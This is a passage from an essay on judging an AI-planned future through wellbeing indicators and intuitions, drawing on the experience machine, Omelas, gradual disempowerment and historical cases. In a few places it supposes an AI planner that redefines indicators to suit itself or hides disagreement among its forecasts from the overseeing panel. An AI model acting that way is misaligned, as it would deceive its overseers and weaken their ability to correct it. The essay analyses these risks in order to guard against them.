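The right row depends partly on whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the original, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open. Mergers raise a similar question. If half the population merged in pairs, it would fall from 20 million to 15 million, and GDP per head would rise by a third with no change in output. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the fall of five million as deaths.

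Counting only humans would avoid these puzzles, but if digital minds can suffer, it could leave out most of the suffering. Reporting humans and digital minds separately seems better. Shulman and Bostrom think both could do very well, because a society with digital minds might be so rich that humans could flourish on a ten-thousandth of its resources. Separate figures would show whether both were doing well, as long as people and machines remained distinct enough to count separately.

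### Who would redefine the indicators

Indicators have stayed useful through large changes because statisticians redefined them. National accountants began to treat research as investment, and price indexes now adjust for improvements in vacuum cleaners. NICE changed how it scores health as recently as 27 August 2026.

Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 people's answers from 2017 in four ways, and the average ranged from 0.833 to 0.891. Since the answers were identical, the whole difference came from the scoring, and analysts can allow for it. An earlier change of questionnaire is harder to interpret. In 2014, 59.6 per cent of English adults reported full health on a version with three possible answers to each question. In 2017, 44.6 per cent did so on a version with five. The two surveys covered different people in different years,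 so some of the fall could reflect a real decline in health.

Statisticians could carry an indicator through fifty years in this way, measuring the same people by the old and new definitions at each revision. But small errors would compound. If each of ten revisions inflated the indicator by 3 per cent, the final figure would be about 34 per cent too high (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34).

It also matters who revises the indicators' definitions. By year thirty, AI systems may be the only ones able to follow the details, and one of them may be the planner. Most of the old definitions would be out of date in a transformed world, so the planner could defend almost any change, and it would be hard to tell whether a revision was honest or just suited the planner. Voters might not be able to prevent this either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds would control the government if they had equal votes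 and greatly outnumbered humans.

The panel can settle some of this before it votes. It can give the power to redefine indicators to a body that the planner does not appoint or advise, and require that body to publish the old figures beside the new ones for at least ten years. The panel should also ask which definitions the forecasts for year fifty assume.

### Pain, early death and coercion

Indicators of severe harm may keep their meaning better than others. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova gives the example of refugee children travelling through Europe alone. The children differ, but they all need safety, food and care, and without these their wellbeing is measurably very low. People agree more easily on what ruins a life than on what makes one good, and severe pain, early death and coercion would probably still ruin lives in year fifty.

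The panel should ask for the number of people affected by these harms as well as the share. If a million of the 20 million humans are in constant pain, the share is 5 per cent. Adding 180 million digital minds that feel no pain cuts the share to 0.5 per cent, but a million people are still in constant pain. A planner could reduce the number by letting those people die, so the panel would also need to watch early deaths.

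Even these measures could lose some of their meaning. Doctors rely on people to report pain, but designers could build a digital mind that suffered and never reported it. If people could live for 1,000 years, a death at 112 might count as early, so the panel would do better to set an age for early death now, such as 70, than to let the definition change.

Coercion is the least reliable of the three indicators, because it means making people act against their will, and a planner might be able to shape what they want. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds to approve of the arrangements they will live under. A count of coerced minds would then be zero. They suggest testing this idea by asking how we would view doing the same to human children. Parents already teach children their values, but many people would object to engineering a child's genes to make the child agree with them.

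## Imagined futures that score well and seem wrong

A count of coerced minds would also be near zero in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Technicians grow people in bottles, fit each for one of five castes, and play lessons to sleeping children until they like the life planned for them. Adults have no families and take soma, a drug that removes bad moods. Almost everyone has work and company, and there are no wars.

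The society in Huxley's *Brave New World* would score very well on satisfaction and stability but not on life expectancy, because its people stay youthful until about sixty and then die quickly. A planner could therefore detect a problem from the panel's figures, but only because Huxley happened to give his characters short lives. If the plan added fifty years to those lives and changed nothing else, the problem would no longer show up in the figures.

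The society seems to lack lasting love, serious art, open-ended science and any chance of becoming a different sort of person. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's controllers, admits most of this and thinks the sacrifice is justified. He says people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". John, who grew up outside this society, claims the right to be unhappy, and Mond points out that this includes the right to hunger and disease.

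A panel that sided with John would reject a plan that makes people content by shaping them to fit it, even if nobody living under it would complain. It would also have to accept that people would be less content. Huxley was writing satire, though, and several of his main characters are miserable, so some readers may be reacting to them rather than to a population that really is content.

### The experience machine

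Unlike soma, Robert Nozick's experience machine takes people out of the real world. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine gives you any experience you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and once inside you forget that you chose it. Everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Felt happiness is as high as it can go. Nozick thought most people would still refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had.

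Many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly for them. Most people do refuse the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

Anyone who accepts the machine also gives up the life they have, so the refusals might show attachment to that life instead of to reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had always been in a machine and could now leave. When life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 3 of 24 chose to leave. When it was the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay in the machine. When he said only that life outside was nothing like the one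 they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith ran a similar test on a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that attachment to the status quo and dislike of risk may explain the refusals.

Weijers tried to separate the causes by changing the scenario in steps. Removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break, raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger called Boris, instead of for themselves, added 12 points. In the last version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, so neither option was the status quo. This added another 12 points, bringing the share who chose the machine to 55 per cent.

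The change directly targeting the status quo therefore accounts for only 12 of about 40 points. An earlier run in 2011 found the same gap, 60 against 48 per cent. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their present lives, so the status quo's true share could be larger, though it is still much less than the whole effect.

Boris's machine life was also far more enjoyable than his real one, so people could choose it for him and still think that reality matters. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one. Lorenzo Buscicchi objects in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

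Buscicchi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that when pleasure is equal, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. The result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

### People, pills and whole societies

Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. People who stayed in the machine may have been holding on to particular people and places, which is not obviously irrational. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reports a test of this idea. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent thought they should accept a place in a machine. Another 101 read that their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would never be in contact again. In that group 68 per cent would accept, although the machine offered only improved copies of the people they had lost. Much of the refusal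 therefore seems to come from loyalty to people.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were also more willing to enter an experience machine. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this may be due to chance. But it fits the prison result, and it suggests that a planner could make the machines popular by making ordinary life worse.

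The wording also affects people's answers. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29 per cent would accept the machine but 53 per cent would take a pill that made their experiences pleasant. The pill leaves people able to see the world as it is, and it is closer than the machine to the mood-altering medicine in the panel's plan.

Most of these studies ask about one person's life, but the panel must judge a society. In 2021 the philosopher Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant pure pleasure, with no simulated life. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future to aim for. The others may have been rejecting a life that resembled heroin addiction, so the result doesn't show what they would think of a richer simulation.

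*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by the economist Arrieta Zefferino, describes a related experiment on deception, in which people chose on behalf of someone whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 42 per cent treated that person's welfare as independent of their beliefs, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and the truth.

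If the panel trusts the majority, even a perfect measure of felt happiness is not enough, and the panel must also ask what people are happy about and whether it is true. If the panel sides with the minority, it needs another reason to refuse the machine, such as the risk that whoever runs it will stop being friendly.

### Contented people without a say

Suppose an AI administration runs the panel's country. People are healthy, rich and satisfied. There are no elections, and nobody asks for any, perhaps because people's wants have adapted in the way Sen described.

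One practical objection to this future is that people who can't dismiss their rulers are safe only as long as the rulers stay good. A hedonist can worry about that as much as anyone. But suppose the administration is certain to stay kind forever. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people still lack freedom because they live at someone else's mercy, as a slave does under a kindly master, while a hedonist would say that they have lost nothing.

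Trusting the reaction here means accepting a lower score. A rival plan might keep elections but offer a life expectancy of 100 instead of 112. Someone can feel sure that a population without a say has lost something important and still not know whether it is worth twelve years of life.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society could reach something like this without anyone choosing it, even if no AI system seeks power. Firms replace workers with cheaper AI. A state that taxes AI and uses it to staff its offices has less reason to care what citizens want. AI also produces more and more of the culture from which people learn what to want. Each of these changes makes the others easier.

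The argument depends on people having two sources of influence. They vote and spend money, but institutions have also had to treat them tolerably because nothing could run without them. The second source could disappear while elections continued and GDP grew. Health and income might fall only much later, when people could no longer change course, so these indicators would show the problem very late.

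This scenario rests on argument, and critics doubt several of its steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in it makes matters worse and that it assumes people will only look on. People have resisted in the past, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, whereas the scenario assumes much the same outcome everywhere.

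Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in this scenario they no longer would. His point about countries seems stronger, since people in one country could see another doing better and copy it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, accepts that people might hand over decisions to AI but doubts that this would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, might govern much better. It also guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. These doubts are reasonable, but an AI system can be aligned with its owner and still leave everyone else without influence. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes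 that people disagree about how serious the problem is, and recommends that more people work on clarifying it.

### One child, and nobody at all

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a joyful city whose people are neither drugged nor stupid. Their happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room, hungry and afraid. Everyone knows about the child, and most people come to accept it, but a few leave the city for good.

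In Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas," a city's happiness depends on one child's misery. The city would score well on any average of wellbeing. If 20 million people rate their lives at 9 and the child's life is a 0, the average is 8.9999996. The child's life is terrible on every theory of wellbeing, but philosophers disagree about whether other people's gains can make up for it.

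Someone who trusts the reaction will refuse any plan that depends on a victim, however many people benefit. Applied strictly, that could be a bad rule, because the panel's country surely has more than one badly neglected child today, and turning down Omelas could leave more children in misery. A defender of the rule can reply that nobody today needs those children to suffer, whereas Omelas depends on its child's suffering. The defender is then objecting to how the city uses the child, as well as to how much the child suffers.

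In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines the opposite extreme, a society with enormous wealth and advanced technology but no conscious beings left. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Total output rises, and for a while output per head rises even faster. If the panel's economy still produced $7 trillion a year but the population fell from 20 million to 20,000, GDP per head would rise from $350,000 to $350 million.

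Almost everyone can see what is wrong without a theory. If that reaction is right, output has no value of its own, and the panel should take into account who benefits from it. That is simple when the machines are tools but much harder when nobody knows whether they are conscious.

### A future that seems fine

Unlike the futures described so far, some flawed futures might not provoke an objection. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* argues that a society could be rich, free and almost without suffering and still lose most of the value it might have had. Its people might treat digital minds as property, for instance, or settle too early on mistaken ideas about what is worth creating.

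He argues in part that the value of a future may behave more like a product than a sum. If it depends on five things, each scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied together, a society that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth achieves a tenth of the best possible value. A society that scores 0.7 on all five achieves about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

The conclusion depends heavily on that multiplication. A plain average would give the first society a score of 0.82. Someone who thinks a decent society nearly reaches the maximum possible value will also see little to worry about. But if MacAskill is right, the panel's reactions, like its indicators, can be too favorable, since a comfortable future with one enormous mistake in it may look fine.

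### Whether to trust the reaction

People who trust these reactions argue that the simplest explanation of why so many people care about truth, freedom, achievement and relationships is that these things are good. The preference also appears outside strange stories, as in the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, where people gave up some expected happiness for more control over their lives or a happier family.

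Sceptics reply that many people caring about something proves little, since most people care about money too. They also doubt that people are judging the scenario as described. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's experience machine gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as fear that it would break down. Guido Löhr tested trained philosophers in 2018 and found that they did no better, and were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the scenario. A panel that can't picture year fifty of a plan seems likely to make more of these mistakes.

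Even without such mistakes, theories of wellbeing would imply different judgments of the cases. In preference theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. In objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

| Future | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
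| *Brave New World* | Good for most people in it | Good, unless wants that others implanted don't count | Lacks love, knowledge and art |
| Experience machine | The best life on offer | Bad for those who want reality, good for the rest | Lacks real achievement and friendship |
| Contented people without a say | Nothing missing | Depends on whether they want a say, or would if they knew more | Lacks self-government |
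| Omelas | Terrible for the child, good for the rest | The same | The same |
| Wealth with nobody there | No wellbeing | None, unless wants without feelings count | Usually none |

The evidence of bias applies to some rows much more than others. Attachment to one's present life could explain why people refuse the machine, and perhaps why they dislike Huxley's society. It can't explain the reaction to Omelas, because the suffering there is someone else's and everyone knows what hunger and fear are like. The panel has more reason to trust a reaction to a familiar harm in an unfamiliar society than a reaction to the society as a whole.

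In doubtful cases, the panel can use the reversal test that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. A panel member who objects to abolishing elections could imagine living in year fifty, among people who are content without them, and consider whether to introduce elections if doing so would make people somewhat less content. Someone who opposes both changes may just prefer whatever exists. Or they may have a good reason, such as the disruption either change would bring, but they should be able to state it.

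### Which cases an indicator could catch

Counting the people in severe misery would easily reveal the problem with Omelas. Huxley's society would do badly on measures of whether people can change their work, read what they like and remain content without the drug. A satisfaction survey would fail inside experience machines because the occupants sincerely believe in the lives they report, but anyone outside could count the occupants. Whether a high count is bad depends on which theory of wellbeing the panel accepts.

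The loss of self-government, by contrast, would not show up in any measure of how individuals are doing. In a country of 20 million, one vote almost never decides an election, so each person loses next to nothing when elections end, but the population as a whole loses its power to change course. A measure of institutions might show this, such as the one missing from the UN's list. Besides whether voters can remove their government, it could cover whether officials would have to obey the next government and how much of the state's revenue still depends on people's work, a share that might fall years before elections stopped mattering.

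Indicators of individual welfare cannot measure some other features of these futures. If the child in Omelas had an incurable disease instead of a jailer, every welfare figure would be the same, and only the reason for the suffering would differ. Bostrom's empty society has no people in it, so nobody is badly off. Everyone in MacAskill's disappointing future might be doing well. To find out what such a future lacked, the panel would have to compare it with other futures people could have had, including ones no planner had proposed.

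## Indicators and intuition as judges of past progress

Nobody can compare futures that people haven't lived in, but the panel can check how well indicators and intuition have judged past changes. That comparison needs a standard independent of both. Someone who says people are wrong about world poverty because the World Bank's figures show it falling is using an indicator to judge intuition, while someone who says GDP misled people about Manchester in the 1840s because life there was plainly wretched is using intuition to judge an indicator. An event everyone can recognise, such as a patient's relapse or a government's fall, could provide an independent standard. But most of the history of progress includes no such event, and even a government's fall doesn't show how well its people had been living.

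The word "intuition" also covers very different judgements, such as a guess about poverty on another continent, a weaver's view of his own wages, and the conviction that slavery is wrong.

### What people get wrong about trends

In the summer of 2017 pollsters asked 10,024 adults in 12 countries how the share of the world's people in extreme poverty had changed over 20 years. Ipsos' *Mind the gap* (2018) reports that 61 per cent said it had almost doubled, and only 7 per cent chose the right answer, that it had almost halved. With three options, random guessing would have scored 33 per cent. Swedes did best, at 25 per cent, and Hungarians worst, at 2 per cent. The poll was part of a study by Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that campaigns against such misconceptions. Its *Global Misconception Study 2019* (2019), which used eighteen questions in 31 countries, again found systematic errors.

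The right answer comes from World Bank estimates, which show the share of people in extreme poverty falling from 34 per cent in 1993 to 10.7 per cent in 2013. Gapminder's *Fact Question 3* warns that the uncertainties are very large, because the poorest people are mostly subsistence farmers and slum dwellers whose circumstances keep changing. But if the 1993 figure is about right, the popular answer would be correct only if extreme poverty had reached 68 per cent by 2013. Surveys have found similar pessimism about child mortality, where the evidence of improvement is even firmer because mothers can report how many of their children have died more reliably than what last year's harvest was worth.

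Most of these people were guessing about places they had never seen, whereas *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) tested a belief about people's own surroundings. People in at least 60 countries say that morality is declining, and have said so for at least 70 years. If they were right, reports of everyday conduct should have got worse. The two psychologists found 107 survey questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from 4.4 million people between 1965 and 2020. According to Reason, the questions included whether people had been mugged in the past year and whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers hardly changed. Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) adds that kindness and honesty may even have increased.

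Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation is that people notice bad behaviour more than good, and that bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than the present. If so, people should see little decline in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. The data fitted this prediction, and Transparent Replications' *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* (2024) confirmed that experiment's main findings.

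Steady answers could hide a change in standards, as they can on the satisfaction ladder. People who have come to expect more kindness might give the same rating to kinder neighbours. Questions about muggings are less prone to this problem. On balance, people seem to report fairly well on the past year but poorly on the past twenty. That weakens one of the panel's safeguards, which was to stop the plan if people who remembered life before it thought things had got worse. In year fifteen they would probably say that people used to be kinder, whatever the plan had done. The panel would learn more by asking the same concrete questions every year and comparing the answers itself.

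### Formulas against experts

The fairest comparisons of intuition with statistics have used predictions that could later be checked. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' forecasts about patients or prisoners with those of simple statistical rules. The rules usually did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 such studies, many of which found the two methods about equally accurate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's statement that no more than 5 per cent favoured the clinicians.

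Statistical methods often have only a modest advantage over expert judgement. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) combined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. In medical diagnosis, prediction rules may have no advantage. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that they are rarely better than doctors' own judgement, and that a method that misses fewer cases generally does so by clearing fewer healthy people.

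To build such a rule, a statistician might take 1,000 released prisoners, record their ages and past convictions, and find out who reoffended within three years. The statistician chooses the weights that best separate the two groups, then tries them on another 1,000 prisoners and compares the results with parole officers' guesses. The rule applies the same weights every time, while an officer who has just read a vivid file may not.

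Finding the weights and testing them both require known outcomes. The panel has no finished cases for year fifty, and a clerk can't record "a good life" as achieved or not after three years. The success of statistical prediction therefore gives almost no support to a satisfaction forecast of 8.1. It doesn't support the members' hunches either, since they have had no feedback on such judgements. Once the first stage is running, though, data from it could be used to build a rule that predicts, say, which residents will leave the new towns within a year.

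Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If it gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A transformed world would contain many such facts, which make rules learned from the past useless. But the panel might not recognise them, because it would need to know how each fact affects the outcome, as we know that a broken leg makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

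### Todd and the Soviet Union

In a 1976 book, the young French demographer Emmanuel Todd famously used infant mortality, suicide, productivity and other indicators to argue that the Soviet Union was close to collapse, as TheArticle's *Defeat of the West?* recounts. He gave it "ten, twenty or thirty years", according to Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*, and it lasted fifteen. Most specialists at the time considered the country a stable superpower.

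Reported Soviet infant mortality fell from 1950 to 1971, then rose until 1975, after which the authorities stopped publishing it. An article preserved in the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* remarks that this silence "speaks volumes". But the rise may not have been real. In 1981 a Soviet planning official attributed it to better record-keeping, especially in Central Asia, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality*. The American researchers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver reached a similar view in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986). Under Soviet definitions of live birth and infant death, small improvements in registration could raise the rate noticeably, and they thought the evidence for a real increase was weak. Todd may have been right about the country partly because of a change in record-keeping.

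Later writers have picked other indicators. *Man-made Disaster* describes Soviet infant mortality as fairly low and finds the warning in life expectancy at age 15, which fell further behind western Europe's throughout the 1970s and 1980s. This may well be the better indicator, but it is much easier to choose one after the collapse. Suppose ten indicators each have an independent 10 per cent chance of worsening over five years for harmless reasons. In the five years before any given collapse, the chance that at least one worsens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even if none of them predicts anything.

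A fair test would also count the countries where infant mortality rose but the state survived, as well as Todd's other forecasts. His later book about the United States described a country already in decline, and in 2024 he announced the defeat of the West. One striking success is some evidence for his method, but much less than it seems when the other cases are left out.

### Output and wages in industrial Britain

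Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, after nearly two years in and around Manchester. He thought industrialists were growing rich while workers gained nothing. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds him largely right about the period. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

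Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He recalculates the rise in output per worker by Allen's method as 39 per cent, and sets out how far estimates of wages differ:

| Estimate for Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, corrected | 39% |
| Real earnings, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein's wages with another price index | 18% |
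| Real earnings, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

By Clark's figures, wages grew more than output, so there is no pause to explain. Neither Allen nor Crafts accepts Clark's series, and Crafts agrees with Allen that living standards lagged. But Crafts thinks labour kept its share of national income, which he puts at 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860, while Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. The difference lies in the prices used to adjust wages. Cotton cloth was becoming much cheaper, so wages grew a great deal when measured in the goods Britain produced, but less when measured in what workers' families bought, which was largely food.

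Population growth had sped up to 1.13 per cent a year. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. *When Did Growth Begin?* also attributes the stagnation to population growth. A worker in 1820 could not see how much poorer Britain would have been if population growth had still lowered wages as it once did.

Heights offer another check, because children who are ill or short of food grow up shorter. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists?*, estimates that nutrition in Britain worsened substantially between 1740 and 1865, with only a partial recovery for people born around 1810. But many height records come from groups such as soldiers. When civilian jobs improve, taller and healthier men may stop enlisting, so the average height of soldiers can fall even if the population's does not. Bodenhorn, Guinnane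 and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, find that the apparent fall in American heights during industrialisation comes mainly from this kind of sample selection. The British evidence may have the same weakness.

Engels described the conditions he saw well but forecast badly. Wages began to catch up with output per worker at about the time his book came out, and from 1840 to 1900 they rose by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. People living under the panel's plan could likewise be right that life had become harder but wrong to expect it to stay that way. If they were told in year ten that wages would catch up by year sixty, they would still be entitled to ask whether that was worth the wait.

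### Before the Arab uprisings

The UN Information Service press release *2010 Human Development Report*, dated 4 November 2010, listed Tunisia among the ten countries whose Human Development Index had improved most since 1970. Protests began there six weeks later, and the president had fled by mid-January.

Other development figures for the region were also good. Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues report in *Unhappy Development* (2018) that extreme poverty had fallen in every developing Arab economy except Yemen's. An index of failing states ranked Tunisia 118th of 177 countries, with first place meaning the greatest danger. Political scientists who specialised in the region were surprised as well, so expert intuition did no better than the index.

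One kind of indicator, people's ratings of their own lives, did fall. Egyptians' average rating dropped from 5.5 to 4.6 between 2007 and 2010. The American polling company Gallup classifies people as "thriving" if they rate their present and future lives highly. Clifton and Morales found in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* that the thriving share had fallen by 17 percentage points in Egypt since 2005. In Tunisia it fell from 24 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2010, while GDP per head rose by nearly 7 per cent, according to HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*.

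Arampatzi and colleagues link the discontent to living standards, poor job prospects and corruption, the same grievances protesters later voiced. School enrolment illustrates how the development figures missed such problems. More children went to school, but teachers were often absent, so families paid for private lessons. An index that counts years of schooling would reflect the higher enrolment but not the absent teachers or the cost of private lessons.

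The development figures were true, however. Life expectancy in the Arab states had risen by 18 years since 1970. Part of the fall in satisfaction may also have come from rising hopes, since young people with better schooling than their parents expected better jobs. The uprisings don't show whether lives had become worse, because people also revolt when their lives improve more slowly than they expected.

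### When indicators disagree

In Britain, wages and heights cast doubt on an account of progress based on output. In Egypt and Tunisia, satisfaction cast doubt on one based on income and schooling. Perhaps the panel should worry less about how high any indicator is and more about whether the indicators are diverging.

Two studies have tested something like this across many countries instead of picking famous cases. *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings* (Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina, 2020) used data on 119 countries from 2007 to 2014. Dissatisfaction made peaceful uprisings more common but had no such effect on violent ones, even after allowing for the objective measures that researchers normally use. *Subjective Wellbeing and Revolutionary Destabilization* (Musieva, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement directly, as how far satisfaction fell below the level expected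 from a country's income. A shortfall predicted armed revolts in lower-middle-income countries and unarmed ones in upper-middle-income countries, but the pattern did not hold for poor or rich countries. The two studies' findings on violence differ, and the panel's country is rich, so the panel can't simply apply the result there.

Even a good warning of this kind would usually be a false alarm. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 countries have an uprising in a given year, and satisfaction lags behind income beforehand in 12 of those 20 and in 98 of the 980 that stay calm. A country with the warning then has a 12 in 110, or 11 per cent, chance of an uprising, compared with 2 per cent for countries in general. That is a good reason to ask people what is wrong, but a poor reason to cancel a plan. The panel would have to name the pairs of indicators in advance, so that it could not pick out a pair that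 fits afterwards, and count the false alarms.

The warnings also depended on who was measuring. An outside company asked Egyptians about their lives, while the Soviet government could stop publishing its own figures on infant deaths. The panel's summary page shows income, lifespan and satisfaction all rising, but a planner that makes all three forecasts can remove any disagreement among them before the panel sees it. The panel should also worry if a series is discontinued.

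### Slavery and forced labour

Some of the worst wrongs in history coincided with economic growth. In 1974 Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that income per head in the American South, counting the enslaved population of nearly four million by 1860, grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1840 and 1860, faster than in the North. Other historians attribute much of that growth to a boom in demand for cotton rather than to any efficiency of slavery, but both sides accept that output rose. From 1830 the Dutch colonial government forced villagers on Java to grow coffee and sugar for export. Exports rose several-fold within ten years, and famine struck parts of the island in the 1840s.

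Indicators of income would have missed the wrong of slavery, but so did the intuitions of many free Southerners, who thought it natural or even kind. Enslaved people knew better, and those who escaped and wrote about it did a great deal to change other people's minds. We can judge both the indicators and the common intuitions of the time by a separate standard here, because hardly anyone now doubts that slavery was wrong, whatever it produced. The case also shows that it matters whose intuitions the panel asks for, because if it consults only people who benefit from a plan, it may get a sincere and confident answer that is badly mistaken.

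### The dispute over long-run progress

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Max Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, argue that life has improved enormously over two centuries. One of Roser's charts shows the share of people in extreme poverty falling from 94 per cent in 1820 to about 10 per cent in 2015. In 2019 the anthropologist Jason Hickel criticised the chart, arguing that reliable poverty surveys began only around 1981 and that earlier figures rest on rough reconstructions of national income. He also argued that many people had lived partly from common land, forests and their own animals. When colonisers or landlords took these away and pushed people into paid work, their money income could rise while they became worse off.

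Hickel also thought the poverty line of $1.90 a day was far too low. At $7.40 a day, he wrote, the number of poor people rose from about 3.2 billion in 1981 to 4.2 billion in 2013. Pinker could reply that their share of the world's population fell from 71 to 58 per cent on the same data. Roser and his colleagues answered the point about common land by saying that historians try to include the food people grew for themselves when they make their estimates.

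Hickel is right that money can be a poor measure of a change that turns unpaid activities into paid ones. His objection applies with some force to the panel's plan, which would reorganise work and towns entirely. Pinker and Roser are right that much of the improvement can be measured without money. About 43 per cent of children died before the age of five in 1800, and about 4 per cent do now. No change in what counts as income could produce that fall. Hickel has also argued from indicators. In 2023 he and Dylan Sullivan used wages, heights and death rates to argue that living standards often fell as regions were drawn into the capitalist world economy.

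They also differ over what to compare the present with. Pinker and Roser mostly compare it with the past, while Hickel compares it with what a world this rich could do for its poorest people. A Cato Institute article compares countries with one another and points out that people in those with higher GDP live longer and are more satisfied, but this doesn't show that GDP can rank one country's possible futures. The panel's plan might easily pass Pinker's comparison by leading to fewer early deaths than today, and still fail Hickel's if another plan could have used the same wealth to prevent most of the remaining early deaths.
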